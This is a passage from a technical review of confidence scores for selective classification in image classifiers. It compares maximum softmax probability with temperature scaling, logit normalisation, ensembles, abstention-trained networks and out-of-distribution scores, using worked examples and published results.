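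That may explain why other researchers found no benefit. Rabanser and Papernot report that temperature scaling lowered ECE on CIFAR-10 and on photographs of cars but did not bring selection closer to the oracle. Zhu and colleagues found that a fitted temperature lowered AUROC in their CIFAR experiments. Networks trained with plain cross-entropy on small datasets are usually overconfident and need a temperature above 1. If the networks in these two studies were also overconfident, the results agree with the survey.

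### Logit normalisation step by step

Cattelan and Silva (2024) asked whether a better score computed from the same logits could repair the bad rankings without retraining. They tested 84 ImageNet classifiers, comprising all those in torchvision and some from timm, particularly ones that Galil and colleagues had highlighted. They tuned on 5,000 images, tested on 45,000, and repeated everything on ten random splits.

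Their best method drops the softmax altogether. It subtracts the average logit $\bar z$ from every logit, computes the $p$-norm of the centred logits, and divides the largest centred logit by it:

$$s_p(z) = \frac{\max_k (z_k-\bar z)}{\left(\sum_j |z_j-\bar z|^p\right)^{1/p}}$$

For example, logits of 3, 1 and 0 average 1.33, so the centred logits are 1.67, −0.33 and −1.33. With $p=2$, the norm is the square root of the sum of their squares, 2.16, and the score is 1.67/2.16, or 0.77. With $p=5$, the score is 0.94. A larger $p$ gives small logits less weight. The score is never above 1, but it isn't a probability.

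Multiplying all the logits by the same positive number leaves the score unchanged, so this method needs no temperature. It does need more than two classes, because with two the centred logits are always $a$ and $-a$, and every input gets the same score, $2^{-1/p}$.

The user has to choose $p$. Cattelan and Silva tried the whole numbers from 0 to 10 (treating 0 as a special case) and kept the one with the lowest AURC on the tuning images. Ordinary temperature scaling instead minimises cross-entropy, so it aims at accurate probabilities. Cattelan and Silva also tuned a temperature on AURC, trying values from 0.01 to 3, and the best value was generally below 1.

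In the last step, the user falls back to MSP if no value of $p$ beats it on the tuning images. With unlimited tuning data, this guarantees that the final score is never worse than MSP, but with a small sample the user can occasionally choose the wrong score.

### Gains for 58 classifiers and none for 26

The table gives the NAURC of two very different classifiers. A value of 0 means a perfect ranking and 1 means a random one. VGG16 is an older and less accurate convolutional network.

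| Confidence score | EfficientNet-V2-XL | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.440 | 0.184 |
| MSP, temperature tuned on cross-entropy | 0.351 | 0.185 |
| MSP, temperature tuned on AURC | 0.196 | 0.184 |
| Logit normalisation | 0.169 | 0.202 |

Normalisation cut EfficientNet-V2-XL's NAURC by 62% and raised its AUROC from 0.773 to 0.874. The network's error rate had never fallen below 5%, but with normalisation it could answer on 55% of the images with 2% errors. This is close to the 62% of images that ViT-L/16-384 can answer on at that error rate with plain MSP. On VGG16, normalisation made the ranking worse, so the fallback would keep MSP and its NAURC of 0.184.

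Cattelan and Silva found considerable gains for 58 of the 84 classifiers and none for the other 26. On average across all 84, normalisation lowered NAURC by 0.069, a temperature tuned on AURC by 0.058, and one tuned on cross-entropy by 0.037. These averages count any loss, and any gain below 0.01, as zero. They are slightly optimistic because they assume the user always knows when to fall back.

The method needs very little tuning data. With 500 tuning images, half an image per class, the average gain from normalisation was still 0.067, while the gain from a temperature tuned on AURC fell to 0.052. Using the same $p$ for every classifier can also work well. The average gain was 0.068 with $p=5$, but only 0.015 with $p=2$.

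After the repair, a classifier's accuracy almost entirely determined its AURC. Cattelan and Silva conclude that the apparent trade-off between accuracy and good selection disappears. The repaired rankings may still be suboptimal, though. Part of the remaining NAURC comes from noisy labels, and part may come from ranking errors that none of these scores can correct. MSP may also be suboptimal for the 26 classifiers without gains, since a score that uses more than the logits might rank their predictions better.

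The 2026 paper *A Canary in the Neural Mine* tests that possibility on a much smaller sample of nine ImageNet networks. It combines MSP with a score based on the features that the network computes just before the logits. The combination helped most where MSP ranked badly on ordinary validation images, and little where MSP ranked well. This pattern held even between two fine-tuned versions of one transformer, ViT-B/16. AUROC rose by 0.42 percentage points for the version where MSP ranked worse and by 0.08 for the other.

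### What a comparison of released models can isolate

Cattelan and Silva change only the score, so the classifier still makes the same errors, and the improvement in EfficientNet-V2-XL's ranking must come from the new score. It is much harder to explain why the model's original ranking was worse than VGG16's, because the two models differ in architecture, training data and training recipe.

The quality of MSP's ranking can vary even within one model family. For torchvision's small network MnasNet, the NAURC of MSP is 0.306 at width 0.75, 0.183 at width 1.0 and 0.327 at width 1.3. Width is unlikely to be the reason, since the ranking is good at the middle width and bad on either side. A difference in training seems more likely, but the scores alone aren't enough to identify it. Normalisation lowers the NAURC to 0.197 at width 0.75 and 0.183 at width 1.3, so the logits of both models already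 contained the information needed for a good ranking.

The same difficulty arises with vision transformers. Galil and colleagues compared seven training recipes, three of which produced the excellent rankings. After ruling out the obvious explanations, they were left with one possible explanation, the batch size (the number of images the network processes per weight update). It was 4,096 in the three successful recipes and at most 2,048 in the others.

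However, the recipes in their table also differ in other ways that could explain the result. Only the three successful recipes used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. They also had a shorter warm-up period at the start of training. All four less successful recipes used CutMix, which pastes a patch of one image into another and mixes the two labels in proportion to area, and none of the successful ones did.

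Galil and colleagues dismiss advanced augmentation because the best transformers were often trained without it. Augmentation could still explain the bad rankings, even though this rules it out as the reason for the good ones. CutMix is a more plausible cause than batch size, given the damage that mixup did in the controlled CIFAR-10 experiments. But the four differences always occur together in the seven recipes, so only training runs that change one at a time could separate their effects.

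The table also suggests that label smoothing isn't the whole explanation. One of the less successful recipes, a version of DeiT III without pretraining, used mixup and CutMix but no label smoothing.

The 84 models are not a representative sample of image classifiers in use, so 58 out of 84 does not mean that MSP is a poor choice for 69% of those classifiers. The libraries contain many variants of a few popular designs, and Xia and colleagues note that the libraries' training recipes aim for the highest accuracy. Cattelan and Silva also added some models partly because the earlier survey had singled them out. A hospital that trains its own network with plain cross-entropy might well get one that behaves like the other 26.

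### Why dividing by the norm helps

Normalisation works because the norm, unlike the softmax, depends on the overall level of the logits. Xia and colleagues proved that, for positive logits that aren't all equal, adding a positive constant to each always lowers the largest logit divided by the $p$-norm. So when two such inputs have the same softmax output, the one with the higher top logit gets the lower score. For example, the logits (4, 2, 1) and (5, 3, 2) both give an MSP of 0.84, but with $p=2$ their normalised scores are 0.87 and 0.81.

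This penalty helps after label smoothing, which tends to leave wrong predictions with higher top logits than right ones at the same MSP. In Xia and colleagues' smoothed networks, normalisation removed most of the damage, though some confident errors in the street scenes remained. Normalisation made little difference to the plain networks, which lack this pattern.

But the theorem doesn't quite cover the method people use, which first centres the logits by subtracting their average. Centring turns both of the examples above into 1.67, −0.33 and −1.33, so they get the same score. Xia and colleagues centre the logits too, but in their networks the average is already close to zero. They acknowledge in an appendix that the variation between inputs is better described as a shift of the few highest logits than of all of them. They also checked the effect directly on a smoothed ResNet-50. Among predictions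 with similar MSPs, the normalised score generally fell as the top logit rose.

An example with 1,000 classes shows how this works after centring. On the first input, the top logit is 8 and the other 999 are just below zero. On the second, the top logit is 10, the runner-up is 8.76, and the other 998 are just below zero. Both inputs have an MSP of 0.75, but the first spreads the remaining probability over 999 classes, while the second gives 0.22 to the runner-up alone. With $p=5$, the normalised scores are 1.00 and 0.92, so the input with the strong runner-up ranks lower.

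This is close to Cattelan and Silva's earlier suggestion that some networks assign too much probability to the least likely classes, and that normalisation helps by ignoring them. For EfficientNet-B3, they found that the classes ranked 100th or lower together counted for twice as much as the runner-up in the MSP formula. Under normalisation, these classes counted for about a fortieth as much. With centred logits, a low top logit at a given MSP usually means that more of the remaining probability lies in these low-ranked classes. The two explanations therefore largely describe the same pattern, one through the top logit and the other through the low-ranked classes, but only Xia and colleagues connect it to a difference between right and wrong predictions.

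Normalisation can also improve the ranking of a network trained without label smoothing. Cattelan and Silva trained a VGG19 network on CIFAR-100 with cross-entropy and simple augmentation, and normalisation again gave the best result. Xia and colleagues saw no such benefit for a plain DenseNet on the same dataset, so practitioners have to use the tuning images to decide whether to normalise in each case.

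### Underconfident and overconfident at once

Cattelan and Silva at first expected large logits to mark the inputs on which a network had become overconfident, and normalisation to help by penalising them. They changed their minds after finding that classifiers with many MSPs above 0.999 tended to rank their predictions well, while the ones that gained most from normalisation were less confident. Reliability diagrams for two of these less confident classifiers showed confidences below accuracy. They concluded that overconfidence isn't necessarily a problem for selection but that underconfidence may be. Xia and colleagues studied much the same kind of network but describe its errors as overconfident.

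The disagreement is mostly about the word. Cattelan and Silva use it in the absolute sense, and Xia and colleagues in the relative sense. A single network can have both problems. Suppose it makes two equally common kinds of prediction:

| | Correctness probability | MSP | MSP at temperature 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No serious rival, the rest spread over 999 classes | 0.95 | 0.60 | above 0.99 |
| One rival with all the rest | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.78 |

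At the original temperature, the network is underconfident on every input, but it ranks the less reliable predictions first, so they are overconfident relative to the others. At half coverage, the selective risk is 0.30, compared with 0.05 under the correct ranking. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises both confidences and corrects their order, which is why underconfident networks can benefit so much from a temperature below 1.

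The low confidence may not cause the bad ranking, since even an extremely underconfident classifier can rank its predictions optimally. In the controlled experiments, label smoothing worsened the ranking, and its softened targets also train the classifier to be less confident. If such training methods often cause both low confidence and bad ranking, we would expect the association that Cattelan and Silva found across classifiers. They also suspect label smoothing and mixup.

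EfficientNet-V2-XL was underconfident. Using one temperature for all inputs, tuned on AURC, achieved 90% of the improvement that normalisation did, so making all the softmax outputs more extreme can correct most of the repairable error. But the temperature that minimised cross-entropy achieved only a third of the improvement. Correcting the underconfidence wasn't enough, because the best temperature for ranking was different from the best for probabilities.

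Across the whole collection, tuning the temperature for ranking calibrated the probabilities less well than tuning it on cross-entropy. The average ECE was 0.131 for plain MSP, 0.104 with the temperature tuned on AURC, and 0.030 with the temperature tuned on cross-entropy. A user who needs both a good ranking and meaningful probabilities can use the normalised logits to decide which predictions to accept and a calibrated softmax output to report how likely each one is to be right.

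## Head-to-head comparisons with other confidence scores

Researchers have proposed many replacements for MSP. Some compute a different score from the same softmax outputs, some train an extra component to recognise errors, and some combine several networks. Unless stated otherwise, the comparisons below use test data that resemble the training data.

### Other summaries of the softmax outputs

Three common alternatives to MSP use the same softmax outputs. Entropy, $-\sum_k \sigma_k\ln\sigma_k$, is low when one class has nearly all the probability, so low entropy counts as high confidence. DOCTOR (2021) uses the sum of the squared outputs, $\sum_k\sigma_k^2$, and subtracting this sum from 1 gives the Gini score. The logit margin is the difference between the largest and second-largest logits.

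With two classes, all three give the same ranking as MSP because each depends only on the top probability. With more classes, the rankings can differ. The table compares two inputs in an eight-class problem.

| Softmax outputs | MSP | Sum of squares | Entropy | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60, with one rival at 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.41 |
| 0.65, with seven rivals at 0.05 each | 0.65 | 0.44 | 1.33 | 2.56 |

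MSP and the margin rank the input in the bottom row higher, while entropy and the sum of squares rank the one in the top row higher. If the outputs are the true probabilities, MSP's ranking is correct, because the answer in the bottom row has a 65% chance of being correct, compared with 60% for the top row.

Another score can therefore beat MSP only when the network's outputs are wrong, and it has to correct the particular error the network makes. The underconfident network in the previous section gave an MSP of 0.60 to inputs with no strong competing class and 0.65 to inputs with one, although it was right far more often on the first kind. The margin would correct that order. Entropy and the sum of squares would both keep the wrong order, because they give lower confidence when the remaining probability is spread thinly over 999 classes.

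### Heads that learn to predict errors

A correctness head is a small extra network that uses the classifier's internal features to estimate whether the classifier's answer is right. The best-known example is ConfidNet, which Corbière and colleagues introduced in 2019. Its head learns to predict the classifier's softmax output for the labelled class. That output is high when the classifier is right and usually low when it is wrong.

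That target has an odd consequence when labels are noisy. A head trained with squared error converges to the average of its target, which here is

$$\sum_k P(Y=k\mid x)\,\sigma_k(x)$$

If the softmax outputs are exact, this is again the sum of the squared probabilities. A perfectly trained ConfidNet would then give the higher score to the wrong input in the table above. A head trained to predict whether the classifier is correct, as 0 or 1, would converge to the probability that it is correct and avoid the problem.

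A more practical difficulty is that a large network classifies nearly all of its training images correctly, so a head trained on them has few errors to learn from. Setting aside images for the head provides more errors but leaves fewer images for training the classifier.

### The FD-Shifts benchmark

Jaeger and colleagues built the FD-Shifts benchmark to compare confidence scores under the same conditions. It covers six image datasets and tests each score on ordinary test images, corrupted images, images from unfamiliar settings or subtypes, and images of classes absent from training. The methods include entropy, Monte Carlo dropout, ConfidNet and Deep Gamblers, which uses a classifier with an output for abstaining. The benchmark evaluates them all by the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC).

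Monte Carlo dropout keeps dropout switched on after training. Each pass through the network switches off a different random set of units, so the softmax outputs vary. One version of the score is the largest output after averaging the passes. Another is the variance of the top output across passes, where low variance means high confidence. Twenty passes take about twenty times as much computation as one.

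Except on new classes, no method in the benchmark beat MSP across the realistic range of failures. A different method could beat MSP on one dataset and lose to it on another, so an engineer who had to choose in advance would have had no good reason to prefer that method. Rabanser and Papernot cite this result as their reason for using MSP as the baseline, and they describe MSP as often hard to beat in practice.

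### Classifiers trained to abstain

Another family of methods builds abstention into training. SelectiveNet, which Geifman and El-Yaniv introduced in 2019, adds a selection head that outputs a number between 0 and 1 for each input. Training minimises the average loss on the inputs the head selects, plus a penalty if the head selects fewer than the user's target share, or coverage. A user who wants several coverages may have to train several networks.

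Deep Gamblers (Liu and colleagues, 2019) treats each prediction as a bet. The softmax gets one extra output, $r$, which represents money the gambler keeps, and the loss for an example with label $y$ is

$$-\ln\Bigl(\sigma_y+\frac{r}{o}\Bigr)$$

The user chooses the payoff $o$. A high $r$ limits the loss if the bet fails, and the system abstains when $r$ exceeds a threshold.

We can work out what this loss would teach a perfect network. Write $p$ for the true probability of the most likely class. If the payoff is between 1 and 2, the outputs with the lowest expected loss have

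$$r=\frac{o}{o-1}\,(1-p)$$

whenever $p$ is above $1/o$, and $r=1$ otherwise. With a payoff of 1.5, inputs whose top class has a probability of 0.9 and 0.8 get an $r$ of 0.3 and 0.6. The order is the same as Chow's rule gives, so the extra output offers nothing that an exact MSP wouldn't. It even loses some information, because every input with $p$ below two thirds gets the same $r$ of 1. Larger payoffs are more complicated, since the best bet can then include the runner-up.

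Self-adaptive training (Huang and colleagues, 2020) also adds an abstention class, but changes the labels during training. After an initial period of ordinary training, it moves each example's target slightly towards the network's own output. Suppose the target for the labelled class starts at 1, the network gives that class a probability of 0.2, and the method keeps 90% of the old target at each step. The new target is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.92, and the remaining 0.08 goes to abstention. If the network keeps getting an example wrong, that example's target gradually shifts towards abstention. *Top-Ambiguity Samples Matter* (Ding, Cao and Luo, 2023) describes self-adaptive training as the best method that doesn't use an ensemble.

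These methods often had better risk-coverage curves than ordinary classifiers with MSP. But they change both the classifier and the score, so either change could explain the improvement. *Towards Better Selective Classification* (Feng and colleagues, 2023) separates the two effects by keeping the trained classifier and replacing its selection mechanism with a score computed from the ordinary class outputs. If the selection head or abstention output had learned something useful about errors, discarding it should have made selection worse.

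Feng and colleagues report that selection improved instead, with the classification scores ahead by a significant margin at every coverage. They conclude that the earlier methods succeeded because their classifier generalises better. This is good evidence about the selectors because the swap leaves every prediction, and therefore every error, unchanged. The result also means that training a network to abstain can be worthwhile even if the user then ignores the part meant for abstaining.

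### Why averaging several networks helps

Deep ensembles are harder for MSP to outperform. The user trains several networks (say, five) on the same data, each with different random starting weights and a different order of examples, then averages their softmax outputs. The ensemble predicts the class with the highest average probability and uses that average as its confidence, so its score is still a maximum softmax probability.

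An ensemble can separate inputs that a single network's MSP ranks equally. Suppose one network gives its answer a confidence of 0.90 on two inputs. Four other networks also give that class 0.90 on the first input, but they give it an average of 0.50 on the second. The ensemble's averages are then 0.90 and 0.58. If the networks disagree more on inputs that they are likely to get wrong, averaging reduces the grouping loss, which no recalibration of one network's MSP can do.

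Ding and colleagues tested where the benefit comes from on three image datasets and three text datasets. For each input, they measured how far the $M$ members' softmax vectors $\pi_i$ lie from their average $\pi_E$:

$$S=\sqrt{\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{M}\lVert\pi_i-\pi_E\rVert^2}{M-1}}$$

They then built two hybrid systems. The first used the ensemble on the half of the inputs with the most disagreement and a single member on the rest, and the second did the reverse. On all six datasets, the first system's risk-coverage curve almost matched the full ensemble's. The second system was hardly better than using one network throughout.

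They also proved that, under simplifying assumptions, an ensemble has a lower selective risk than its members over some range of low coverages. In their setup, each input is either definite, meaning all members give exactly the same outputs, or ambiguous, meaning their outputs vary. Members make more errors on ambiguous inputs but are sometimes almost certain about them.

For five ensemble members to average 0.99 on a class, each must give it at least 0.95, because their shortfalls from 1 can total at most 0.05. A single network needs only one high output to reach the same confidence. The main step of the proof shows that, for an ambiguous input, the probability that the confidence of an ensemble with $M$ members reaches a threshold $t$ is at most a constant times $(1-t)^M$. With five members, raising the threshold from 0.98 to 0.99 cuts this bound by a factor of 32. The share of definite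 inputs above the threshold only about halves, so ambiguous inputs become rarer among the accepted ones.

This part of the argument is about ranking. The bound on the ensemble's risk counts every accepted ambiguous input as an error, so the bound would be no lower if the ensemble answered those inputs better than its members do. However, it applies only to thresholds near 1, and its constant can be very large if members trained on the same data make nearly the same mistakes. The hybrid experiment includes all coverage levels but doesn't isolate ranking, because the ensemble also changed some answers on inputs where members disagreed.

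### The CIFAR-100 comparison

Rabanser and Papernot compared MSP, temperature scaling, self-adaptive training and a five-member ensemble on CIFAR-100. They used a small network with two convolutional layers, ResNet-18 and the much larger WideResNet-50. They measured E-AURC and ECE and averaged the results over five random seeds.

Temperature scaling consistently lowered ECE compared with plain MSP but left E-AURC largely unchanged. Self-adaptive training slightly improved both metrics, and the ensemble reduced E-AURC the most. With the small network, the ensemble reached an E-AURC of 0.065 and an ECE of 0.019. The same general pattern held on CIFAR-10 and on photographs of cars. The paper concluded that only methods that reorder predictions can bring selection meaningfully closer to the oracle.

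The result for temperature scaling supports that conclusion, because temperature doesn't change the answers or the accuracy. The results for the other two methods are less clear, because both change the classifier. Ensembles, for example, usually make fewer errors than their members, and E-AURC doesn't fully remove the effect of accuracy.

A short calculation gives the size of that effect. For a classifier with accuracy $a$, the area under the oracle's risk-coverage curve is $1-a+a\ln a$. A random order has an AURC of $1-a$, so its E-AURC on a large test set is $-a\ln a$, and for any other order

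$$\text{E-AURC}=\text{NAURC}\times(-a\ln a)$$

Suppose a single network and an ensemble both have a NAURC of 0.25, but the network's accuracy is 75% and the ensemble's is 79%. The ensemble's E-AURC is 14% lower (0.047 versus 0.054), although its ranking is no closer to perfect. At accuracies below about 37%, a more accurate classifier instead has a higher E-AURC for the same NAURC.

The same formula shows how much the small networks' rankings could still improve. The factor $-a\ln a$ is never above 0.368, so the ensemble's E-AURC of 0.065 means a NAURC of at least 0.18, whatever its accuracy. On the car photographs, self-adaptive training with the small network had an E-AURC of 0.166, which means a NAURC of at least 0.45. Its ranking was therefore at least 45% of the way from perfect to random, even though its confidences were fairly accurate on average, with an ECE of only 0.058.

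Rabanser and Papernot acknowledge that methods applied during training can change both ranking and accuracy, which makes it hard to determine which change produced the gain. They attribute the gain from self-adaptive training to the reordering of predictions, while Feng and colleagues attribute it to a better classifier. Swapping the selectors is a better test than E-AURC, which can't distinguish between these explanations on its own.

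A similar swap would test whether ensembles improve ranking. It would keep one member's answers and score each by the ensemble's average probability for the class that member chose. Accuracy would stay fixed, so any improvement in AURC or AUROC would have to come from ranking. The theory and the hybrid experiment make such an improvement likely, but the CIFAR-100 comparison doesn't measure it.

An ensemble of five networks also takes about five times as much computation as one network, both in training and in use, so a fair comparison might give the single network the same amount of computation. Rabanser proposes saving copies of one network at several points during training and using their predictions in place of an ensemble's, which avoids training extra networks. Other researchers distil the ensemble into one network that learns to reproduce its members' varied outputs. In a large survey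 of ImageNet classifiers by Galil and colleagues, distillation improved ranking more than any other training method.

### Testing for errors that MSP misses

Each comparison so far can show only that one particular score does not outperform MSP. A more general test is whether any auxiliary model can predict the classifier's mistakes better than MSP does. Rabanser and Papernot take this idea from work by Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues (2025) on when a predictor can estimate its own loss.

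Let $\ell$ be 1 if the answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. MSP implies a forecast of the loss, $1-\text{MSP}$, and an auxiliary model makes its own forecast $q(x)$. The auxiliary model's advantage is the amount by which it lowers the squared error:

$$\text{Adv}=E\bigl[(\ell-(1-\text{MSP}))^2\bigr]-E\bigl[(\ell-q)^2\bigr]$$

The best possible forecast is $1-\eta_h(x)$, one minus the correctness probability, and its advantage equals the mean squared distance between MSP and $\eta_h$. If even this forecast has no advantage, MSP is pointwise calibrated and its ranking is optimal. If the largest possible advantage is $\text{Adv}^*$, the earlier bound on ranking regret gives

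$$R(c)\le\frac{\sqrt{\text{Adv}^*}}{c}$$

The corollary in Rabanser and Papernot's appendix bounds the loss by $\sqrt{2\,\text{Adv}^*}$ at every coverage $c$, without dividing by $c$. That version is false. Suppose 1% of inputs have an MSP of 0.90 but are right only half the time, while the other 99% have an MSP of 0.89 and are right 89% of the time. The largest possible advantage is 0.01 × 0.4², or 0.0016, so the corollary limits the loss to about 6 percentage points. At 1% coverage, however, MSP accepts only the first group and is right 50% of the time instead of 89%, a loss of 39 points. The proof drops a factor of $1/c$ on the grounds that $c$ is at most 1, but that factor makes the bound larger, so it can't be dropped.

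They are also wrong to describe a large advantage as proof of a poor ranking, because the auxiliary model also gains from correcting confidences that have the wrong values but are in the right order. The theorem by Gollakota and colleagues links the advantage to violations of multicalibration, which are errors in the confidence values within subgroups and may or may not change the order.

The test is therefore informative mainly when it shows no advantage, and only if the auxiliary model is good enough to have revealed one. To separate ranking from calibration, a tester could recalibrate MSP before computing the advantage, or rank the test set by the auxiliary forecast and compare its AUROC with that of MSP.

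### What the loss predictor found

Rabanser and Papernot ran the test with ResNet-18. They trained the classifier on 80% of the training images and used the other 20% to train a small network to predict the classifier's errors from the 512 features just before the logits. They repeated this after every epoch and plotted how the advantage on test images had changed since the first epoch.

On CIFAR-10, the change stayed near zero for every method. On CIFAR-100, the advantage rose substantially for MSP, with or without temperature scaling, but hardly at all for self-adaptive training and ensembles. On the car photographs, the change stayed near zero only for the ensemble.

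The rise after temperature scaling is the most useful of these results. Temperature scaling removes most of a network's overall overconfidence, so the loss predictor had probably detected differences between inputs that the softmax outputs get wrong. That suggests MSP leaves ranking error on CIFAR-100 that information in the network's own features could help reduce. This is compatible with FD-Shifts, where learned heads failed to beat MSP consistently, because MSP can leave room for improvement that no current method exploits reliably.

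The flat curves are weaker evidence because a change near zero means only that the advantage was about the same as after the first epoch, not that it was small. The loss predictor also has few errors to learn from on CIFAR-10, only about 500 in the 10,000 images set aside if the classifier is right about 95% of the time.

For the ensemble, the predictor received the average of the members' features. Separately trained networks arrange their features differently, so averaging mixes unrelated quantities and may hide signals present in each member.

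### How tuning and metrics decide the winner

MSP has no settings, while most competing methods have several. Deep Gamblers needs a payoff, self-adaptive training needs a rate at which targets move, and Monte Carlo dropout needs a dropout rate and a number of passes. If researchers tune these on a selective-prediction metric but leave MSP as it is, part of the competing method's lead may come from the tuning. Tuning can also improve MSP a lot. For EfficientNet-V2-XL, a temperature tuned on AURC more than halved NAURC. MSP is much harder to beat when researchers use the same labelled images to choose its temperature or normalise the logits.

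Comparing MSP with many other scores creates a further bias. If ten other scores are exactly as good as MSP and their results differ only by chance, one of the ten will come first ten times out of eleven on average. Choosing the best score on one set of images and reporting its result on another removes this bias from the reported figure.

The choice of metric also matters, since the leading confidence scores changed on most datasets when Traub and colleagues replaced AURC with AUGRC. Both metrics reward a more accurate classifier. If a team can replace its classifier, it should count that accuracy as a gain, so an ensemble may be the right choice even if its confidence ranks predictions no better. But a team that must keep its classifier needs a comparison in which only the score changes, and the case for replacing MSP is weaker in such comparisons.

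## Tests on shifted inputs, unseen classes and minority groups

Ranking by MSP can fail on new inputs even if the correctness probability of each input stays the same. Suppose a hospital's classifier gives half of its scans an MSP of 0.9 and the other half an MSP of 0.8. Its answers at 0.8 are right 80% of the time. Of the scans at 0.9, 90% are sharp, with a correctness probability of 0.95, and 10% are blurred, with a correctness probability of 0.45. Its answers at 0.9 are therefore right 90% of the time, so MSP is marginally calibrated. Answering only at 0.9 cuts the error rate from 15% to 10%.

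Then the hospital buys a cheaper scanner, and half of the scans with an MSP of 0.9 are blurred. Accuracy on scans with that score drops to 70%, so answering only those scans now gives a 30% error rate, compared with 25% for answering everything. MSP never distinguished sharp scans from blurred ones, but the old mix of scans hid the problem.

A ranking can also fail because the network has to extrapolate to inputs unlike its training data. Heng and Soh distinguish covariate shift, in which the inputs look different but the classes stay the same, from semantic shift, which introduces new classes. Using a classifier trained on photographs of cats to recognise paintings of cats is an example of covariate shift.

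### Corrupted images and a new hospital

Rabanser and Papernot tested a CIFAR-10 classifier on CIFAR-10-C, which adds synthetic corruptions to the test images at five levels of severity, and a cancer detector on Camelyon17, where the test images come from a different hospital. Both shifts pushed selective accuracy further below the oracle's, and stronger corruption widened the gap. They conclude that the classifiers made wrong predictions with high confidence and that abstaining no longer isolated the easy inputs.

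A rise in E-AURC alone doesn't show that the ranking got worse, because E-AURC also rises when the classifier makes more errors. If accuracy falls from 95% to 70% and NAURC stays at 0.25, E-AURC rises from 0.012 to 0.062, although the ranking is no further from perfect.

AUROC is a better guide here. In *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, Shin and Kim measured it for MSP on several shifted versions of ImageNet. For the transformer ViT-B/16, the AUROC was 0.878 on ordinary validation images and between 0.853 and 0.860 on four groups of computer-made corruptions, which lowered accuracy but did fairly little damage to the ranking. It was 0.827 on ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, sculptures and other renditions, and 0.684 on ImageNet-A. ResNet-50 fell from 0.876 on ordinary validation images to 0.554 on ImageNet-A, close to random. The photographs in ImageNet-A were chosen because they had fooled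 an earlier network, so the results on it overstate the effect of an ordinary change of camera. Training also matters, since label smoothing did more harm on sketches than on photographs in the controlled experiments.

### Confidence far from the training data

ReLU networks, whose units pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero, can make arbitrarily confident predictions on inputs far from their training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved this with a scaling argument in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*.

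Such a network divides the space of inputs into finitely many convex regions. Within each region, every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. Now take an input $x$ and multiply it by a growing number $\alpha$. Because there are only finitely many regions and each is convex, the input eventually enters one region and never leaves it. From then on,

$$z_k(\alpha x) = \alpha\, v_k\cdot x + a_k$$

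where $v_k$ and $a_k$ are the weights and constant for class $k$ in that region. The top class's lead over any other class $j$ is $\alpha\,(v_k-v_j)\cdot x$ plus a constant, so it grows without limit and the MSP approaches 1. With two classes and no constants, a lead of 1 gives an MSP of 0.73. Moving the input 5 times as far out gives 0.993, and 10 times as far gives 0.99995. The result holds for almost every $x$, as long as no two classes have identical weights in the final region.

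No threshold below 1 rejects such inputs once they are far enough out. Temperature scaling doesn't help, because dividing the lead by $T$ only means that the input has to be $T$ times as far out. With logit normalisation, the constants become negligible and the scale cancels, so the score settles at a value that depends on the direction of $x$ and isn't guaranteed to be low.

Hein and colleagues checked the argument by scaling up images of random noise until the network's confidence reached 99.9%. The median scaling factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10. Pixel values have a maximum, so real images can't be scaled up this way and the theorem doesn't apply to them directly. But when the scaled noise was forced back into the valid range, the CIFAR-10 network's confidence was still above 95% on 99.9% of the images.

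They also trained networks to give low confidence to noise, including noise altered to raise their confidence. This cut the share of overconfident noise images from 99.9% to 3.4% on CIFAR-10, but only to 50.2% on a dataset of house numbers. Test accuracy barely changed. The theorem still applied to the new networks, and on CIFAR-10 the median scaling factor merely rose to 45.3.

Unfamiliar photographs are less extreme than scaled noise. The normally trained CIFAR-10 network had an average MSP of 0.95 on its own test images and 0.80 on the house numbers, which belong to none of its classes. Galil and El-Yaniv showed in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (2021) that an attacker can also alter inputs to corrupt the confidence ranking without changing accuracy.

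### Unseen classes

If an input belongs to a class absent from training, its correctness probability is zero, whatever the softmax gives. A system that receives a mixture of known and unseen classes therefore needs to know two things about each input. Write $\rho(x)$ for the probability that $x$ belongs to a known class, and let $\eta_h(x)$ be the correctness probability if it does. Then

$$P(\text{right}\mid x) = \rho(x)\,\eta_h(x)$$

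Even a perfect MSP gives only the second factor. Suppose one input has an MSP of 0.90 and a 50% chance of belonging to a known class ($\rho = 0.50$), while another has an MSP of 0.70 and a 95% chance ($\rho = 0.95$). If both MSPs are exact for known classes, the answers are right with probability 0.45 and 0.67, so MSP ranks the two inputs in the wrong order.

Out-of-distribution detectors are designed to measure the first factor, and ranking by that alone is no better. A photograph of an animal halfway between a wolf and a husky clearly belongs to the known classes, but the classifier's answer may well be wrong. *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data* (Xia and Bouganis, 2022) showed that some detectors get better at separating known from unseen classes partly by getting worse at separating correct answers from errors within the known classes.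 Both correct answers and these errors come from known classes, so giving them similar scores helps the detector, even though a selective classifier should reject the errors.

The energy score, $\ln\sum_k e^{z_k}$, is high when any logit is high, so it can indicate that an image resembles something in the training data. Logits of 10, 0 and 0 give an energy of 10.0 and an MSP of 0.9999. Logits of 10, 10 and 0 give a higher energy, 10.7, although the top two classes are tied and the MSP is only 0.50.

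Xia and Bouganis measured how well confidence scores rank right answers above ordinary errors and above inputs from unseen classes. They tested a ResNet-50 trained on 200 ImageNet classes against nine sets of unseen classes, ranging from related ImageNet classes to medical images and pure noise. The first column of figures gives the AUROC for ordinary errors, and the second gives it for unseen classes.

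| Score | Ordinary errors | Unseen classes |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.904 | 0.910 |
| Energy | 0.821 | 0.921 |
| ViM | 0.806 | 0.923 |
| SIRC (MSP and residual) | above 0.902 | 0.926 |

Compared with MSP, energy and ViM gain about 0.01 AUROC on unseen classes and lose 0.08 to 0.10 on ordinary errors. The AUROC for a mixture is the weighted average of the two columns, so energy beats MSP only if at least 89% of the inputs that the system should reject come from unseen classes. Results also vary widely across the nine datasets in the average. ViM was far better than MSP on noise but worse on the related ImageNet classes, which are probably the more realistic test.

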